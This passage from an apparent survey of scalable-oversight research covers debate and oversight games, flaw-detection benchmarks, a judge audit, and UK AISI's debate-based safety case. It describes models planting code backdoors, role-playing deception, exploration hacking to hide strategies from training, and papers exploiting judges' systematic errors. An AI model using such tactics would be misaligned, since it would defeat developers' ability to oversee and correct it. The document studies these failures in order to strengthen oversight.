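In Wargames, as in Debate, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Mafia, both skills improved, but oversight improved faster. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern. Stronger models won more often when they wrote the backdoors, mainly because more of their backdoors worked, though the working ones were no harder to detect.

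The researchers then used these trends to estimate how likely a chain of oversight is to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The table gives the estimates for a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

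| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right 50 per cent of the time, whereas an overseer acting at random would almost never win the other games, so Debate may be less safe than its much higher success rate suggests. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, although in Debate it levels off at about 50 per cent.

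These figures are extrapolated, not measured. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and the estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line. The models were also role-playing deception as instructed. The slopes are more informative than the percentages because they show that a wider rating gap can favour either side, depending on the task.

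### Did the judge find the real flaw?

A judge may reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, in which case it may get harder questions wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that can test for this. They contain correct and flawed solutions to difficult questions, with experts' notes on where many of the flawed ones go wrong. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban. After the researchers removed unreliable items, the mathematics set had 190 solutions and the programming set had 1,266 arguments about whether a program was correct.

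The table shows the best scores by any model tested. The F1 scores treat correct solutions as the positive class, and the last column shows the share of flawed items for which the model identified the same error as the expert.

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.87 | 87% |
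| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% |

GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed science solutions but worse at identifying what was wrong with them, so being good at one skill doesn't guarantee being good at the other. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40 per cent of these, compared with 26 per cent for the human experts, although the experts agreed with each other so little that some items may be ambiguous.

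In a test of debate, an experimenter could count a rejection as sound only if the judge's reason matched the expert's. If accuracy fell on harder questions, this check would also help show whether the judge was just more confused or critics were winning with invented flaws. The second would be worse for training, because the judge's errors would reward dishonesty.

The researchers had models or experts insert many of the flaws, and these may not resemble the flaws that a model trained to mislead would produce. Models from 2025 also matched or beat individual experts on most of the datasets, so the datasets are better suited to testing weak judges than to finding the limits of the strongest ones.

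### An audit before relying on debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a particular critic and judge before using debate to reward a model. Their two conditions suggest an audit with three steps:

1. Collect a small sample of answers to the kind of task in question, and establish which ones are right.
2. Ask the critic whether each answer is right, and ask the judge the same question without showing it the critique. The critic should have the higher macro-F1.
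3. Show the judge the critiques and find out whether it verifies them.

The sample must be large enough to give a precise estimate. With 120 puzzles, the 95 per cent interval for the Gemini pair's 14-point gain from debate ran from 6 to 23 points. Even with nearly 1,000 coding problems, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points. A sample of a hundred answers might reveal a critic's large lead over the judge, but probably not a small one.

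The third step is harder, because a judge's written reasoning can look like verification when the judge is really following the critic. A more direct test would be to plant errors in the critiques, either by attaching a false objection to a correct program or by having the critic approve a faulty one. A judge who checks the critiques should usually reject these errors, while one who defers to the critic will accept them. *FindTheFlaws* could supply material, since some of its arguments about programs are wrong.

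If the pair fails, Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for objections that the judge can test, such as an input that makes the program fail. They also suggest asking the judge to name the check that would best distinguish the proposer's account from the critic's. They have not yet tested either suggestion.

A pair that passes the audit once may fail it later, because training can change how a critic behaves, as it did in the DeepMind experiments. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit on new answers as training continues.

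### What would a safety case need from judges?

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a model that does AI research for the company that built it. The model works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

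1. Debate training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. When both debaters play this way, the model gives wrong answers no more often than some small error rate.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Judges matter most for the second claim. The sketch uses a language model to simulate human judges. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, but it needs limits on two kinds of systematic error: people's errors about the truth and the model's errors in simulating people's verdicts. Researchers could estimate the first kind by comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. UK AISI acknowledges that the results might not apply to other fields and that nobody knows how low the error must be.

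The fourth claim suggests how to set that level. UK AISI assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. If the model takes 1,000 actions and 1 per cent of them are wrong, it might get about ten chances to do harm. The claim would then hold only if serious sabotage took clearly more than ten harmful actions.

As a further check, the company would hold several debates about the final paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. This would do little to stop a paper that exploited a systematic error in the judge, because such a paper would probably pass every debate.

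Experiments have tested only some of what the case needs.

| Requirement | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| People make few systematic errors | Human verdicts on debates about stories and scientific facts | Verdicts on AI research, with debaters trained to exploit people's errors |
| A model can simulate human judges | Arnesen and colleagues' judge, which they trained on people's verdicts | Whether people would still agree with it after debaters had trained against it |
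| Training finds nearly the best strategies | Guan and Hou's experiment with a very small model, in which it did not | Prover-estimator training with capable models |
| Debaters don't hide good strategies during training | None from debate experiments | Whether developers could detect this |
| Correct answers have stable arguments | Theory only | How often this is true of real research questions |

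The fourth requirement concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it didn't want people to learn about. UK AISI did not know how to rule this out and considered it a major gap. It also expected good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and concluded that the whole argument was not strong with 2025 techniques.

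### Do the results apply to people and to tasks without known answers?

Developers most need scalable oversight for tasks where they can't measure error rates, such as planning research. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect plausible but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise in these tasks than in mathematics, where a judge has something definite to check.

Their mathematics test may have been unusually hard in one respect, though. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the problem itself. A judge that could reject a solution for one bad step would have an easier job.

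To partly test whether a protocol misleads its judge, experimenters can plant a flaw in work that nobody can fully check, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries and Auditing Sabotage Bench does with research code. They can then measure how often the judge misses the planted flaw. This method measures false rejections less reliably, because the original work may contain real faults that nobody has noticed.

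Results from model judges are also a poor guide to how human judges will perform. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped people more than it helped most models, perhaps partly because the models already knew more of the answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that their judge and proposer had similar designs and training data. People overseeing a far more capable AI might make quite different mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment is more realistic for cases where developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

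People can't supply the huge number of verdicts that training requires, but they could still help test a protocol as its debaters are trained further. Researchers could train debaters against a model that imitates human judges, then show people debates from several stages of training. If people's accuracy fell along with the model's, the debaters would have learned tricks that work on both. If only the model's accuracy fell, the model would have failed to imitate people, but the protocol might still work with human judges. Liu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, using models to select rewritten speeches before showing them to people. Those speeches shifted people's verdicts too, so people may share at least some of the weaknesses that researchers find in model judges.
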